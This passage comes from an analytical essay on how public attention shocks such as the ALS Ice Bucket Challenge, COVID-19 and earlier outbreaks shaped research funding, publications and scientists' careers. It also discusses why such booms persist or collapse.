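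The association first paid for four projects that it had already chosen but had been unable to afford. It committed $18.5 million to them according to Alzforum, or $21.7 million according to CenterWatch's *Ice Bucket Challenge a boon for ALS research*. The largest was a program to speed up clinical trials. Another linked three California laboratories developing drugs, and the other two sequenced patients' genomes. Other donors had offered to match some of the association's contributions, so waiting would have risked losing that money.

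One of the sequencing projects was the American branch of Project MinE, an international search for ALS genes. In the spring of 2014, before the challenge, the geneticist John Landers had asked the association for $1 million to join the project. The association liked the idea but had no money for it. Other scientists had freezers full of DNA samples that they could not afford to sequence. These researchers did not have to change topic to use the new money, so the high cost of changing direction that Myers found in biomedicine hardly applied. The first grants therefore mostly sped up work that researchers already wanted to do.

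The association then slowed down and consulted scientists, care staff and patients about how to spend the rest. A year after the challenge, it had not yet committed nearly $40 million of the $77 million. Jonathan Katz, who ran an ALS center in San Francisco, thought it reasonable to save money for better research later. Steven Perrin, the head of a smaller ALS charity that had quickly assigned its own $4 million, thought the decisions were too slow for people with so few years to live. Patients alive in 2014 could benefit only from fast results, but rushing to spend $77 million in a field used to about $6 million a year from the association would probably have funded weaker projects.

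The ALS Association spread its research awards over several years. The itemized list in its *ALS Ice Bucket Challenge Commitments* adds up to about $30 million for 2015, $21 million for 2016, and between $10 million and just over $20 million a year for 2017–2019. The list's research total of $122.5 million is more than the challenge raised for all purposes, so some of it must have come from other income.

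The ALS Association remained larger after the challenge than before it. In a later account of its finances, the association reported that its national office spent an average of $17.5 million a year in the four years before the challenge and $35.7 million in the four years after it, excluding the year of the challenge. Average revenue rose less, from $20.2 million to $28.4 million, leaving a gap of about $7 million a year that the association could cover only while its reserves lasted.

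Critics worried that the money had come at the expense of other causes, such as heart disease or the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The size of the gifts can't show whether it did, because someone who gave the average $46 to ALS might otherwise have given it to another charity. Sohn reports that some analysts nonetheless dismissed the worry because most gifts were small.

### What the evaluation could measure

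In 2019 the association published an evaluation of its spending by RTI International, a nonprofit research institute. The association had an interest in the results, and in an article that Giving Compass reprinted, it described the work as an evaluation of its own research program with RTI's help. RTI used the association's grant records, NIH funding records, data from the funded projects and a survey of the researchers the association funded.

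According to RTI International's *New Report Quantifies Acceleration of ALS Research Following the Ice Bucket Challenge*, the ALS Association awarded 322 grants to 237 scientists from 2014 to 2018. Researchers it funded discovered five new genes connected to ALS and later won $208.6 million in follow-on funding from the NIH. Of the 53% of researchers who answered the survey, 84% said the association's support had accelerated their work quite a bit or very much. The ALS Association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019) reports that the association's annual research funding had risen by 187%.

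These figures show where the money went, but the published results include no comparison group, such as scientists whose applications the association narrowly rejected. Without one, nobody can tell how much the grantees would have achieved anyway. The association presumably chose promising researchers, who might also have won NIH funding without its help. The survey doesn't solve this problem, because its respondents had received the money and might want more.

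RTI found that the grantees' annual output of papers rose by 20% after the challenge. But Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in global amyotrophic lateral sclerosis research from 2000 to 2022*, found that the ALS literature as a whole grew by an average of 6.35% a year, or about 28% over four years (1.0635⁴ ≈ 1.28). The grantees may have done no better than the field. The comparison is rough, because growth in those years may have differed from the average and RTI expected its figure to rise once databases had finished indexing papers from 2018.

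RTI reported that the NIH had invested $415.9 million in the association's grantees since the challenge, including the $208.6 million. The NIH's figures for all ALS research in fiscal years 2015–2019 total only $367 million, so some of the $415.9 million probably went to work on other subjects.

The discoveries are real, but it is hard to say how much the challenge contributed to each. Landers's team used money from the challenge to help identify NEK1, a gene whose variants the researchers linked to 3% of ALS cases. Hrastelj and Robertson reviewed three new studies in *Ice bucket challenge bears fruit for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2016) and wrote that charities enriched by the challenge had funded the studies "at least in part". Don Cleveland of the University of California San Diego credits challenge money with helping his team identify another promising target, the gene STMN2, in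 2019. A Harvard team independently found the same gene at the same time, which suggests that the discovery would not have been delayed long without Cleveland's grant.

Newspapers called one early result from Philip Wong's laboratory at Johns Hopkins a breakthrough. It explained how a protein that clumps together in ALS patients may kill cells. Marantz (2015), in *Did the Ice Bucket Challenge really lead to ALS research breakthroughs?*, objected that the study used mice and cultured cells, built on 20 years of work and had six other sources of funding. Marantz thought the other funders would have made the discovery possible without the association's $160,000. Wong, however, told Sohn that his group had been stuck until the money paid for a sequencing analysis and a graduate student to do it. A small grant can matter a great deal if it pays for the missing step, so the association's share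 of the funding is a poor measure of its influence.

### Newcomers to the disease

RTI's count of 237 scientists doesn't separate those who already worked on ALS from those new to it. Merit Cudkowicz of Massachusetts General Hospital told Alzforum that about 10% of her colleagues at the hospital's institute for neurodegenerative disease had worked on ALS in 2014, and that about half had ALS projects a year later. This is one person's impression of one institute, and her colleagues already studied related diseases. They may have added an ALS project without dropping anything else.

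A 2020 survey offers some evidence that such newcomers stay. *The positive impact on translational research* reports responses from 51 scientists who had completed projects for AriSLA, an Italian charity that funds ALS research. Of these, 21 had not worked on ALS before their grant, and all 51 were still working on it. Scientists who had left the field were probably less likely to respond, and AriSLA's grants did not come from a single viral fundraising campaign. Still, the survey shows that a first grant can lead to lasting work on a disease.

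The association put little of its windfall into fellowships for new researchers. Its list shows $500,000 for postdoctoral fellowships in 2014 and $600,000 in 2019, though ordinary grants also paid for students and postdocs, including some in Wong's laboratory.

### Two drugs, one withdrawn

In 2023, the challenge appeared to have helped produce two new treatments, Relyvrio and Qalsody. Camero (2023), in *A decade later*, wrote that researchers had developed both with challenge funds, which sped up work already in progress. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Relyvrio in September 2022 and conditionally approved Qalsody in April 2023.

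After years of campaigning by patients, the FDA approved Relyvrio based on a phase 2 trial, which is smaller and normally less definitive than a phase 3 trial. In the phase 3 trial, which followed 664 patients for a year, Relyvrio slowed the disease no better than a placebo. Alzforum's *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS* gives a p-value of 0.667 for the main result. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in two trials out of three.

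The manufacturer, Amylyx, withdrew Relyvrio from the US market in April 2024 (Fortune, *ALS drug will be pulled from US market*, 2024). The ALS Association stood by its decision to push for early approval, given the phase 2 results. But on its tenth-anniversary page, it listed only Qalsody and an older drug, Radicava, as new treatments since the challenge (ALS Association, 2024).

Qalsody treats a rare inherited form of ALS by blocking production of a toxic protein. Cleveland, whose team helped develop it, valued the challenge money because it was fast and flexible. Scientists were already getting promising results with similar methods before 2014, so the challenge may have sped up the drug's development but did not start it. As of September 2025, ALS had three approved therapies, all of which slowed the disease only moderately, according to GAO's *Rare Diseases* (2026), a report by the auditors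 of the US Congress.

### The rise in federal money

The largest change in funding came later, from the government. Camero credits the challenge with raising the NIH's ALS funding from $49 million in 2015 to a projected $220 million in 2024. Comparing ALS with other diseases makes the challenge's role less certain. The table gives NIH spending in millions of dollars. Like ALS, Huntington's disease and spinal muscular atrophy are rare diseases of the nervous system, and frontotemporal dementia shares some genetic causes with ALS.

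| Fiscal year | ALS | Huntington's disease | Spinal muscular atrophy | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 44 | 65 | 15 | 26 | 503 |
| 2013 | 39 | 55 | 13 | 32 | 504 |
| 2014 | 48 | 50 | 16 | 37 | 562 |
| 2015 | 49 | 39 | 11 | 36 | 589 |
| 2016 | 52 | 37 | 10 | 65 | 929 |
| 2017 | 78 | 47 | 11 | 91 | 1,361 |
| 2018 | 83 | 52 | 12 | 94 | 1,789 |
| 2019 | 105 | 48 | 13 | 158 | 2,240 |

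The figures come from the 2016 and 2020 editions of the NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories*. They are estimates because the NIH does not budget by disease and a single project can count toward several categories.

ALS funding was about $105 million in 2019. It would have been about $44 million if it had changed at the same rate as the combined total for Huntington's disease and spinal muscular atrophy, and $205 million if it had grown as fast as funding for frontotemporal dementia. Frontotemporal dementia had no viral campaign, but it belonged to a group of dementias that the NIH counted with Alzheimer's disease, whose funding quadrupled. Some of that money may also have reached ALS, because researchers often study ALS and frontotemporal dementia together.

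ALS funding barely changed in the first two years after the challenge, then rose by half in 2017. Scientists with early grants from the association would have needed about that long to collect results and win NIH grants. But Alzheimer's funding was also growing fastest in those years, so the timing fits more than one explanation.

Much of the rise in NIH spending on ALS after 2019 came from the Accelerating Access to Critical Therapies for ALS Act, which Congress passed in December 2021. The NIH and FDA awarded $276 million under the act from 2022 to 2025. According to I AM ALS's *ALS organizations come together to advocate for FY25 funding priorities to Congress*, the NIH estimated that it spent $206 million on ALS in 2023, of which $131 million was outside the act. The act therefore provided about $75 million that year, or three quarters of the increase since 2019.

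The act also changed what the money paid for. GAO found that 45% of the awards went to grants for giving patients experimental drugs outside clinical trials and collecting data on the results. About 750 people should receive drugs this way. This reflects the priorities of patients who can't wait for a trial or don't qualify for one. A panel of scientists might have divided the money differently.

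The challenge may have helped bring about the act by making ALS familiar to legislators and by doubling the budget of a charity that lobbies them. But the association lists only about $0.7 million of challenge spending on advocacy, all for work on FDA guidance, and patients with a fatal disease had reason to lobby without the challenge. By 2018 much of the public had forgotten what the buckets were for, while patient groups kept pressing Congress. In February 2026, after a campaign by 30 ALS organizations, Congress approved a record $315 million for ALS research across the federal government, according to the Les Turner ALS Foundation's *Congress Approves Increase in Federal ALS Research Funding for FY 2026* (2026).

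## COVID-19 and earlier disease outbreaks

An outbreak of a new disease raises both public attention and need, so their effects are harder to separate than in the case of the Ice Bucket Challenge. But outbreaks happen often enough that researchers can compare shocks of very different sizes. Research on SARS, H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika rose quickly after each outbreak and then declined. Research on COVID-19 did the same on a far larger scale. The pandemic also closed laboratories and schools, which makes it hard to tell how attention alone affected the rest of science.

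### Four outbreaks before COVID-19

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*, counted papers on four diseases in Web of Science, a database of journal articles.

| Disease | Outbreak | Year papers peaked | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | December 2002–July 2003 | 2004 | 5,685 |
| H1N1 influenza | March 2009–August 2010 | 2011 | 15,409 |
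| Ebola | December 2013–January 2016 | 2016 | 6,489 |
| Zika | April 2015–November 2016 | 2018 | 5,428 |

The number of papers on SARS peaked at 716 in 2004 and then declined for 15 years. Some decline was reasonable, because nobody is known to have caught the disease since 2004. But judging by the totals, scientists still published about 300 papers on SARS in an average year outside the peak.

Ebola is a rare case of a disease that caused a second shock. Another outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in July 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of Ebola papers, which had been falling since 2016, then fell slightly faster. However, their data stop at the end of 2019, only a few months after the declaration, so they would not show a later response.

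Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric Trends for Coronaviruses and Other Emerging Viral Infections*, measured each disease's share of all papers in medicine and biology. They found that research on emerging diseases drops drastically once an outbreak is contained, and that a fairly small number of researchers in a few countries had studied SARS and MERS. They also cite Head and colleagues' finding that funding for Ebola, Zika, influenza and coronaviruses was highest after an outbreak. One of the researchers told The Jerusalem Post, in *Epidemic research subsides after outbreaks*, that this pattern had left the world "woefully unprepared" for COVID-19. Zhang and colleagues' paper counts also fell, so growth in other research does not fully explain the falling shares.

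None of these booms was large compared with medical research as a whole. Helder Nakaya of the University of São Paulo analyzed 29 million articles on diseases and found that neither Ebola nor Zika was among the 20 most studied, even after their outbreaks, according to Schleunes in *Image of the Day*. He had expected both to be among the most studied.

### Three thousand alerts

Four outbreaks are too few to establish a general pattern. *(How) Do Health Shocks Reallocate Research Direction?* (Zhou, Garg and Fetzer, 2026) combines the WHO's online outbreak alerts with data on research and disease in 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2021. According to the supplement to an earlier version, *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*, a language model extracted the disease, place and date from 3,134 alert pages and identified the diseases studied in about 308,000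 papers from 524 journals of general medicine, experimental medicine and pharmacology.

The researchers then used an event study, which lines up the data around each alert, with the year of the alert as year 0. For each year, the model estimates how far research on the disease departs from what the trend in places and diseases without an alert would suggest. The method treats the timing of alerts as nearly random, which is reasonable because scientists can rarely predict an outbreak, and any earlier rise in research should appear in the estimates for the years before the alert. But the WHO issues alerts because people are falling ill, so the method measures the combined effect of attention and need.

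Research rose quickly after outbreak alerts, both in the affected countries and worldwide. Zhou, Garg and Fetzer report in *Geography of Medical Knowledge* that the surges were largest for prominent new threats such as COVID-19, Ebola and Zika, and smaller and shorter for persistent diseases such as malaria. In their September 2025 version of the paper, Garg and Fetzer (2025) found that the most lethal threats drew the strongest response. Responses were also much stronger in the 2010s than in the 1990s, and digital connectivity helped explain how large they were. This could mean that news of an outbreak now reaches more scientists, but well-connected countries also tend to have more money for research.

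The preprint of *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* calls these increases "rapid and durable", which seems to contradict the long decline after SARS. Much of the difference comes from the length of time each study covers. Zhou and colleagues summarize the effect of an alert as follows:

change = average effect in the *w* years after the alert − average effect in the *w* years before it

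Zhou and colleagues average the increase in papers over *w* years after an alert, setting *w* to two, three or four. Suppose research on a disease is at its expected level before an alert, then exceeds that level by 40, 30, 20 and 10 papers in the next four years. The average increase is 35 papers over two years and 25 over four. Both are large, although three quarters of the surge has disappeared by the fourth year. An increase can therefore look durable on this measure and still vanish within a decade. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues call the surges rapid but no longer call them durable.

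The studies also count different things. The set of 524 journals excludes journals specializing in virology or infectious diseases, where much of the work on SARS would have appeared. Zhou and colleagues average over many diseases, including some that recur, while SARS disappeared. The evidence therefore supports an increase lasting a few years after a typical alert, but doesn't show that one outbreak permanently raises research on a disease.

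It is also unclear how well research follows need between outbreaks. Zhou and colleagues found that countries' research had become more than twice as responsive to their own disease burden since 1990. Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025) describes a study that also found a better match between research and burden, but attributes most of the improvement to diseases happening to shift toward what scientists were already studying.

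### Two million authors

Before 2020, scientists wrote about 50 papers a month on coronaviruses. In April 2020 they submitted 8,159, according to *Global health science leverages established collaboration network to fight COVID-19* (2021). Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues (2024) found in *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce* that nearly 2 million authors had produced 718,660 publications on COVID-19 by August 2024. About one in ten people who published anything in those years published on the disease. Automobile engineering was the last of 174 scientific fields to publish on it, in the autumn of 2020, according to *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*.

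Many scientists moved into COVID-19 research before funding shifted to it. Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* reports that COVID-19 papers in 2020 were substantially less likely than other papers to cite a grant, and that grants mostly supported scientists who stayed close to their earlier work. Scientists who were well advanced in their careers and already very productive were the most likely to move into COVID-19 research. The usual difficulty of changing topic would suggest the opposite, but established scientists also have staff and spare funds that students don't.

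COVID-19's share of all scientific publications peaked at 4.7% in September 2021 and stayed above 4% for another year. By July 2024 it had fallen 60%, to 1.9%. Its share of the most-cited papers fell faster. Of the 100 most-cited papers published in 2020, 65 were about COVID-19, compared with 24 for 2021 and 7 for 2023.

By the summer of 2023, recorded deaths from COVID-19 had fallen by more than 95% from their last peak, so research declined much more slowly than deaths. Some of the later papers reported old work that had been slow to publish, and deaths don't measure the need to study long-term illness or the next variant. Ioannidis and colleagues found steeper declines after Zika, H1N1 and Ebola. They also found that papers mentioning these three diseases became more common again in 2020, entirely because of papers that were also about COVID-19. A search for "Ebola" alone would therefore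 have wrongly suggested that Ebola research had revived.

The pandemic changed the work of even those people who already studied coronaviruses. *Topic evolution, disruption and resilience in early COVID-19 research* (2021) found that some of the earlier research communities survived, but that their topics changed significantly and the new research was less cohesive.

### Quick answers and better ones

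A crisis may also push researchers too far toward quick solutions. *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (2021) presents a model in which firms choose between inventions that are quick to develop and better ones that take longer. Suppose a modest drug takes one year and a much better drug takes three. In a severe crisis, society needs both sooner, so more firms start working on them. With more competitors, each firm has a stronger reason to choose the modest drug, because another firm may finish first. Once the modest drug is on sale, the better one is worth less, since patients already have a treatment. The firm that sold the modest drug doesn't bear this loss, so too many firms choose to develop the quicker drug.

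This is a possible route to distortion in the strict sense, because the model compares what firms do with what would be best for society. The model applies most directly to companies competing for profit, but academic researchers also compete to be first. *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* argues that most of the peer-reviewed COVID-19 literature was of low quality, partly because scientists worked in haste and outside their expertise. The major successes it lists include vaccines and adaptive randomized trials, which can drop failing treatments and add new ones as results arrive. The vaccines were good and were developed quickly, but governments had promised to buy them in advance, which made it less risky to aim for a better product.

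### Whether the newcomers went back

Ioannidis and colleagues write that the pandemic created a new scientific workforce of more than half a million people, whose citations come mostly from work on COVID-19. "Workforce" is a strong word for this group, since only about 126,000 of the 584,000 authors had published five or more full papers in their careers. Many of the rest may have been doctors or students who helped with one or two papers and never intended to become researchers.

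Among scientists in the top 2% of their subfield by citations, 31% published something on COVID-19, but only 210 got more than half of their citations from it. The others who published on it may not have returned to their old subjects soon afterwards, because a scientist with 10,000 citations from earlier work could study only COVID-19 for four years and still get less than half of their citations from it.

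No study seems to have followed individual scientists to see whether they resumed their earlier topics. The published version of Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues' *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* leaves open what the COVID-19 workforce will do next. The best available evidence is indirect. By 2023, only four subfields still had most of their top-cited authors publishing on the disease: emergency and critical care medicine, virology, public health and geriatrics.

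Scientists should usually find it easier to return to their earlier research topics than to leave them, because they keep their old knowledge and often their equipment. But Ioannidis and colleagues think some teams will find it difficult. A laboratory that has hired people and won grants to study one virus can't simply resume its plans from 2019.

### What other research lost

Riccaboni and Verginer (2021) concluded in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* that COVID-19 had displaced other work in the life sciences. Publications on other clinical trials dropped significantly, and funding for publications unrelated to COVID-19 fell markedly. But *Global health science leverages established collaboration network to fight COVID-19* found that other health research stayed at about 51,000 papers a month, even rising slightly. The second study covers only the first months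 of the pandemic, when scientists were still submitting work they had done before it. The total can also stay stable while one kind of research declines.

The drop in clinical trials is poor evidence that attention alone displaced research. By July 2020 the pandemic had led to the suspension of 1,200 trials, according to the published version of *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, and clinical researchers had lost access to the facilities they needed. A cancer trial can't enroll patients who are staying away from the hospital, even if its investigators are as interested in cancer as they were before.

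*Publication Patterns' Changes due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that biomedical journals accepted COVID-19 papers much faster than usual, partly by delaying other papers. Editors and referees have limited time, and they gave more of it to the pandemic. The delays did not necessarily reduce the amount of other research.

The effect on new work was much larger than the effect on finished papers. In *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) surveyed American and European scientists who led their own research, in April 2020 and again in January 2021. In the second survey, they asked how much work the scientists had done in 2019 and 2020, and whether any of it concerned COVID-19. About a third had worked on the disease, and they reported almost no change in output, but the others did report changes.

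| Scientists not working on COVID-19 | Change from before the pandemic |
|---|---|
| Total working time | −5% |
| New publications | −9% |
| New submissions | −15% |
| New research projects | −36% |

The last figure amounts to about one lost project per scientist, compared with a normal rate of about three a year. Publications held up better because researchers could write up old data at home. The share of all surveyed scientists who started no new project rose from about 9% in 2019 to 27% in 2020.

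### Attention, closed laboratories and childcare

The 36% fall in new projects was among scientists who did not move to COVID-19, so it doesn't measure how much other research was displaced when scientists took up that subject. Displacement of that kind would be hidden among the scientists who did move. A scientist who usually starts three projects a year on malaria, and in 2020 started one on malaria and two on COVID-19, would report no change in the number of new projects, although malaria had lost two.

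Attention to COVID-19 could still have hurt scientists who kept working on other topics, for example if they lost funding or collaborators. In 2020, the fraction of author pairs who had not previously published together rose by roughly 40% on COVID-19 papers and fell by about 5% on other papers. This is consistent with collaborators moving to pandemic research, but also with a year without conferences or chance meetings.

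Building closures clearly disrupted research at first. In an early survey by Myers and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, 91% of scientists said their institution was closed to nonessential staff, and they lost more time for research than for teaching, fundraising or other tasks. By January 2021, however, average working time was only about 4% below its earlier level. The decline in new projects was similar across fields, and only biochemists differed significantly from the average. If closures had remained the main obstacle, the decline should have been worst in fields that depend on laboratories.

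The similarity of the declines across fields is also evidence against attention as the main cause, because funders and collaborators who turned to COVID-19 had far more reason to leave other biomedical research than to leave mathematics or history. Women and scientists with young children reported the largest declines in new projects, which suggests that childcare contributed. Extra teaching, stress and the loss of in-person conversation could also have affected every field. Gao and colleagues' results are correlations from a voluntary survey, so they don't show exactly how much each cause contributed, but most of the 36% decline probably came from disruption rather than the popularity of COVID-19 research.

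Later publication counts fit this interpretation. In *The long shadow of COVID-19*, Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado (2025) found that scientific output in most of the Western countries they studied peaked in 2021 and fell in 2022 and 2023, even when they excluded the life sciences and biomedicine. Researchers may have used up the ideas they had before the pandemic without starting enough new projects to replace them. But output kept growing in China and India, and Rousseau and colleagues say they can't fully explain the pattern.

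Any harm that the focus on COVID-19 did to research on other diseases may appear later, among scientists who trained during the pandemic. In a 2021 article in Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, two virologists warned that laboratories had moved trainees from other diseases to COVID-19, leaving fewer young scientists to learn about other threats. The article gives no count of these trainees.

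### West African scientists after Ebola

An outbreak can help some researchers in the affected countries and hurt others. Fry (2023), in *Crisis and the Trajectory of Science*, studied scientists in West African countries struck by the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Those with relevant experience published more, mainly because they worked on Ebola papers with scientists from high-income countries, while those without it published less. Research on other subjects also fell.

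This was an absolute loss, not just dilution, but attention again wasn't the only cause. Liberia and Sierra Leone closed their schools during the epidemic, and the disease overwhelmed their hospitals. The comparison between experienced and inexperienced scientists is still useful because both groups lived through the same disruption. They differed in whether they had something to offer the foreign teams that arrived.

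The gain was real, but Fry found that any benefit from the scientists' greater visibility did not seem to spread in the long run to research on other subjects or to projects led by Africans. This matters partly because, by Zhang and colleagues' figures, African countries contributed to many papers on Ebola but supplied the first author of relatively few, and research on Ebola began to shrink after 2016.

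### Vaccines, preprints and canceled grants

The most valuable scientific legacy of COVID-19 may be the proof that messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines work in large numbers of people. mRNA carries instructions for making a protein, and manufacturers can adapt the vaccines to another virus by changing those instructions. In 2024 the FDA approved an mRNA vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus. But political support for mRNA vaccines has weakened, and in August 2025 the US health department said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

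Preprints, papers posted before peer review, became a normal way to share medical results. Ioannidis and colleagues found about 72,000 on COVID-19 and set aside more than half as duplicates of journal articles or earlier preprints. The main server for medicine, medRxiv, had opened only in June 2019. It still operates, and Ioannidis and colleagues posted their own study of the decline in COVID-19 research there in 2024. A server costs little to run and is useful for any disease, so it is more likely to last than a program tied to one virus.

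Scientists tracked the evolution of the COVID-19 virus more closely than that of any earlier pandemic virus. The virologist Edward Holmes wondered in Scientific American whether the virus seemed to change rapidly partly because it was being watched so closely. A new influenza strain might look just as changeable under the same surveillance. Researchers now have the methods to find out, but they would also need a steady supply of samples, which is harder to maintain when few people are being tested.

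Funding for research on future pandemics proved less secure. In March 2025 the US government ended grants for dozens of projects because the COVID-19 emergency was over, according to EHN's *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid*. Nine of the awards supported centers developing antiviral drugs against a wide range of dangerous viruses, and others paid for vaccines against coronaviruses that might spread from animals to people. A senior NIH official told Zimmer and Mandavilli (2025) that calling all of this research COVID-related was "a complete inaccuracy". The link to COVID-19 had probably helped these projects win funding, and officials later used it as a reason to cancel them.

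## What the five booms have in common and where they differ

The five booms had very different causes, but in most of them the field grew quickly and then lost part of its gains. The table compares each field at the start of its boom with the same field about ten years later, or at the latest date with usable figures.

| Boom | Source of the shock | Main channel | Money later | People or papers later | Displacement |
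|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Soviet satellite, 1957 | Students | Shrinking by about 1970 | Three times as many doctorates in 1970 as in 1955, twice as many by 1980 | Some in teaching, mostly before Sputnik |
| Nanotechnology | Government program, 2000 | Money and labels | Four times the 2001 level in 2010; nearly a fifth lower by 2024, after inflation | No count of people | Not shown |
| Biodefense | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Money | In 2025, over a quarter below 2005, after inflation | No count of people | Disputed; one small loss of money |
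| ALS | Viral campaign, 2014 | Donations | NIH funding of $206 million in 2023, up from $48 million in 2014 | No count of newcomers | Not shown |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic, 2020 | People | US government ended many grants in 2025 | Share of all papers 60% below its peak by mid-2024 | Disputed; disruption explains most losses |

All five fields were larger at the last count than before the shock, and all but ALS research were smaller than at their peak. This growth alone is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because most of science grew over the same decades.

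The booms rarely displaced other work, probably because new money paid for most of the growth. Displacement occurred where a boom relied on something that could not grow as fast. Physics teachers had limited hours for a class of 40. NIAID had to buy anthrax vaccine out of existing budgets, so it shortened other grants. Journal editors who hurried COVID-19 papers into print delayed other papers.

### Four possible conditions for persistence

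A law or a separate budget line should help a boom last, since someone has to act to end it, but budget lines seem to protect research mainly from neglect and much less from leaders who want to end it. Biodefense had its own budget at NIAID for more than two decades. Nanotechnology, however, outlived the legal authorization for its spending because agencies kept funding it from their ordinary budgets. An official body doesn't guarantee survival either. The US government launched the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2023 and idled it in June 2025, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

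People trained for one subject also have a reason to stay in it. Most researchers who published on COVID-19 had another specialty to return to, and the number of papers fell within a few years. Physics fits this pattern less well, because the number of new doctorates fell by almost half once jobs disappeared, even though its graduates had spent years on their training. A large trained cohort can keep a field big while leaving little room for the next cohort.

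Shared tools make it easier for researchers to stay in a field after a boom. In nanotechnology, the administration's 2026 budget request would have cut funding for laboratories and instruments by about half the percentage proposed for the program as a whole. Biodefense had equally specialized laboratories, yet its funding fell substantially after inflation. Some tools, such as the preprint server medRxiv, outlast the boom that made them popular.

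Research on a problem can decline before the problem is solved. COVID-19 still causes long-term illness that doctors can't cure, but research on it declined. American physicists largely stopped teaching the interpretation of quantum mechanics while its main questions were unanswered. ALS also has no cure, but its funding has kept rising, and unlike the other two, it has a group of patients and relatives who have kept pressing Congress to act.

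Five cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and most combinations have no example. Nanotechnology and biodefense, the two longest-lived programs, were also both defined broadly enough to cover new purposes, which isn't one of the four conditions. Biodefense expanded from anthrax to influenza, and nanotechnology was presented first as a contribution to climate policy and later as a contribution to military strength. A broad definition helps a program survive, but it also makes the work look more persistent than it is, because officials can count it under the same name even as it changes.

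### When a boom might leave a field worse off

None of the five cases proves distortion, because nobody has combined an agreed standard with a good estimate of what would have happened without the shock. The cases offer some evidence on three likely causes of distortion.

Funding can grow faster than a field can absorb it. NIAID's biodefense budget grew sixfold in one year, when few scientists had worked on the most likely weapons. A much larger sample also suggests that quick work has less influence. *Faster alone vs. further together* (Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.54 million papers that mentioned one of 25 crises, including Hurricane Katrina and the release of ChatGPT. Authors working alone published about 100 days sooner than teams, but their papers averaged 6 scholarly citations, compared with 15 for teams of two to four and 25 for teams of five to nine. Timing doesn't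 explain the gap, because the solo papers had slightly more time to collect citations. However, Coles and colleagues point out that promising ideas may attract more co-authors.

Rapid spending seems less risky when good projects are already waiting for money. The COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly and worked well, which suggests that speed itself does not cause the damage. The ALS Association's first grants, also made quickly, support this too, because they went to projects it had already chosen.

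Who defines the field may also matter. Officials left molecular assemblers out of the main plans for nanotechnology, and microbiologists objected to priorities built around weapons. But biodefense soon came to include coronaviruses, and NIAID's research on them later helped vaccine developers. A definition imposed from outside a field may therefore not be bad.

Funders also influence which needs researchers respond to. Zhou and colleagues found that research in lower-income countries had become more responsive to those countries' own diseases. When they left out research with philanthropic funding, the estimated improvement was nearly 40% smaller. Corporate funding remained focused on profitable chronic diseases. The estimates are uncertain because, according to the study's supplement, only about a tenth of the papers had funding information.

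Finally, mistakes should last longer if nobody can check the results. A large trial showed that the ALS drug Relyvrio did not work, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Nobody ran a comparable test of molecular assemblers, so the argument about them remained a matter of judgment. But checking only helps if the people making decisions have a reason to care about the answer. The ratio of Soviet to American graduates was easy to check against published tables, and it still helped a law pass Congress.

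### How scientific bubbles burst

*Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) examines 28,504 biomedical subfields, containing nearly 1.9 million papers, to test whether a popular subject is more likely to collapse if its ideas have not spread beyond a small circle.

They measured this spread, or diffusion, in two ways. A model placed every paper in a "scientific space" based on its medical subject terms and in a "social space" based on its authors, where papers by people who often work together are close. The diffusion index is the average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cited them in the current or previous year. Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, as in Hill and colleagues' measure of pivots. If a subfield's citations come mostly from its own collaborators, the index is low however many there are.

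A collapse is an unusually sharp fall in citations. For each year, Kang and colleagues calculated:

*z* = (change in yearly citations over two years − the subfield's average two-year change) / standard deviation of its two-year changes

Suppose a subfield usually gains 10 citations over two years, with a standard deviation of 50. If it loses 130, *z* is (−130 − 10)/50 = −2.8. In the main analysis, a subfield had collapsed if its *z* fell below −2.64, among the lowest 0.5% of all values, and the changes that followed were also below average. By the end of 2019, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7%, had collapsed.

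By the age of 20, 22.5% of the tenth of subfields with the lowest social diffusion had collapsed, compared with 9.1% of the tenth with the highest. Social diffusion predicted collapse better than diffusion in scientific space did. Kang and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups share methods and assumptions, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce their findings.

The main example is research on regenerating the heart with stem cells, led by Piero Anversa. A 2002 paper from his group received 55% of its citations in its first five years, but these citations did not spread to more distant groups over time. Other researchers could not replicate the group's early findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and its partner hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. By contrast, an important paper on cancer immunotherapy from 2000 received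 only 12% of its citations in its first five years, and its influence spread steadily. Misconduct makes the Anversa case extreme, but collapses were generally more common where elite scientists wrote a larger share of the papers, which gives some support to the concern about who defines a field.

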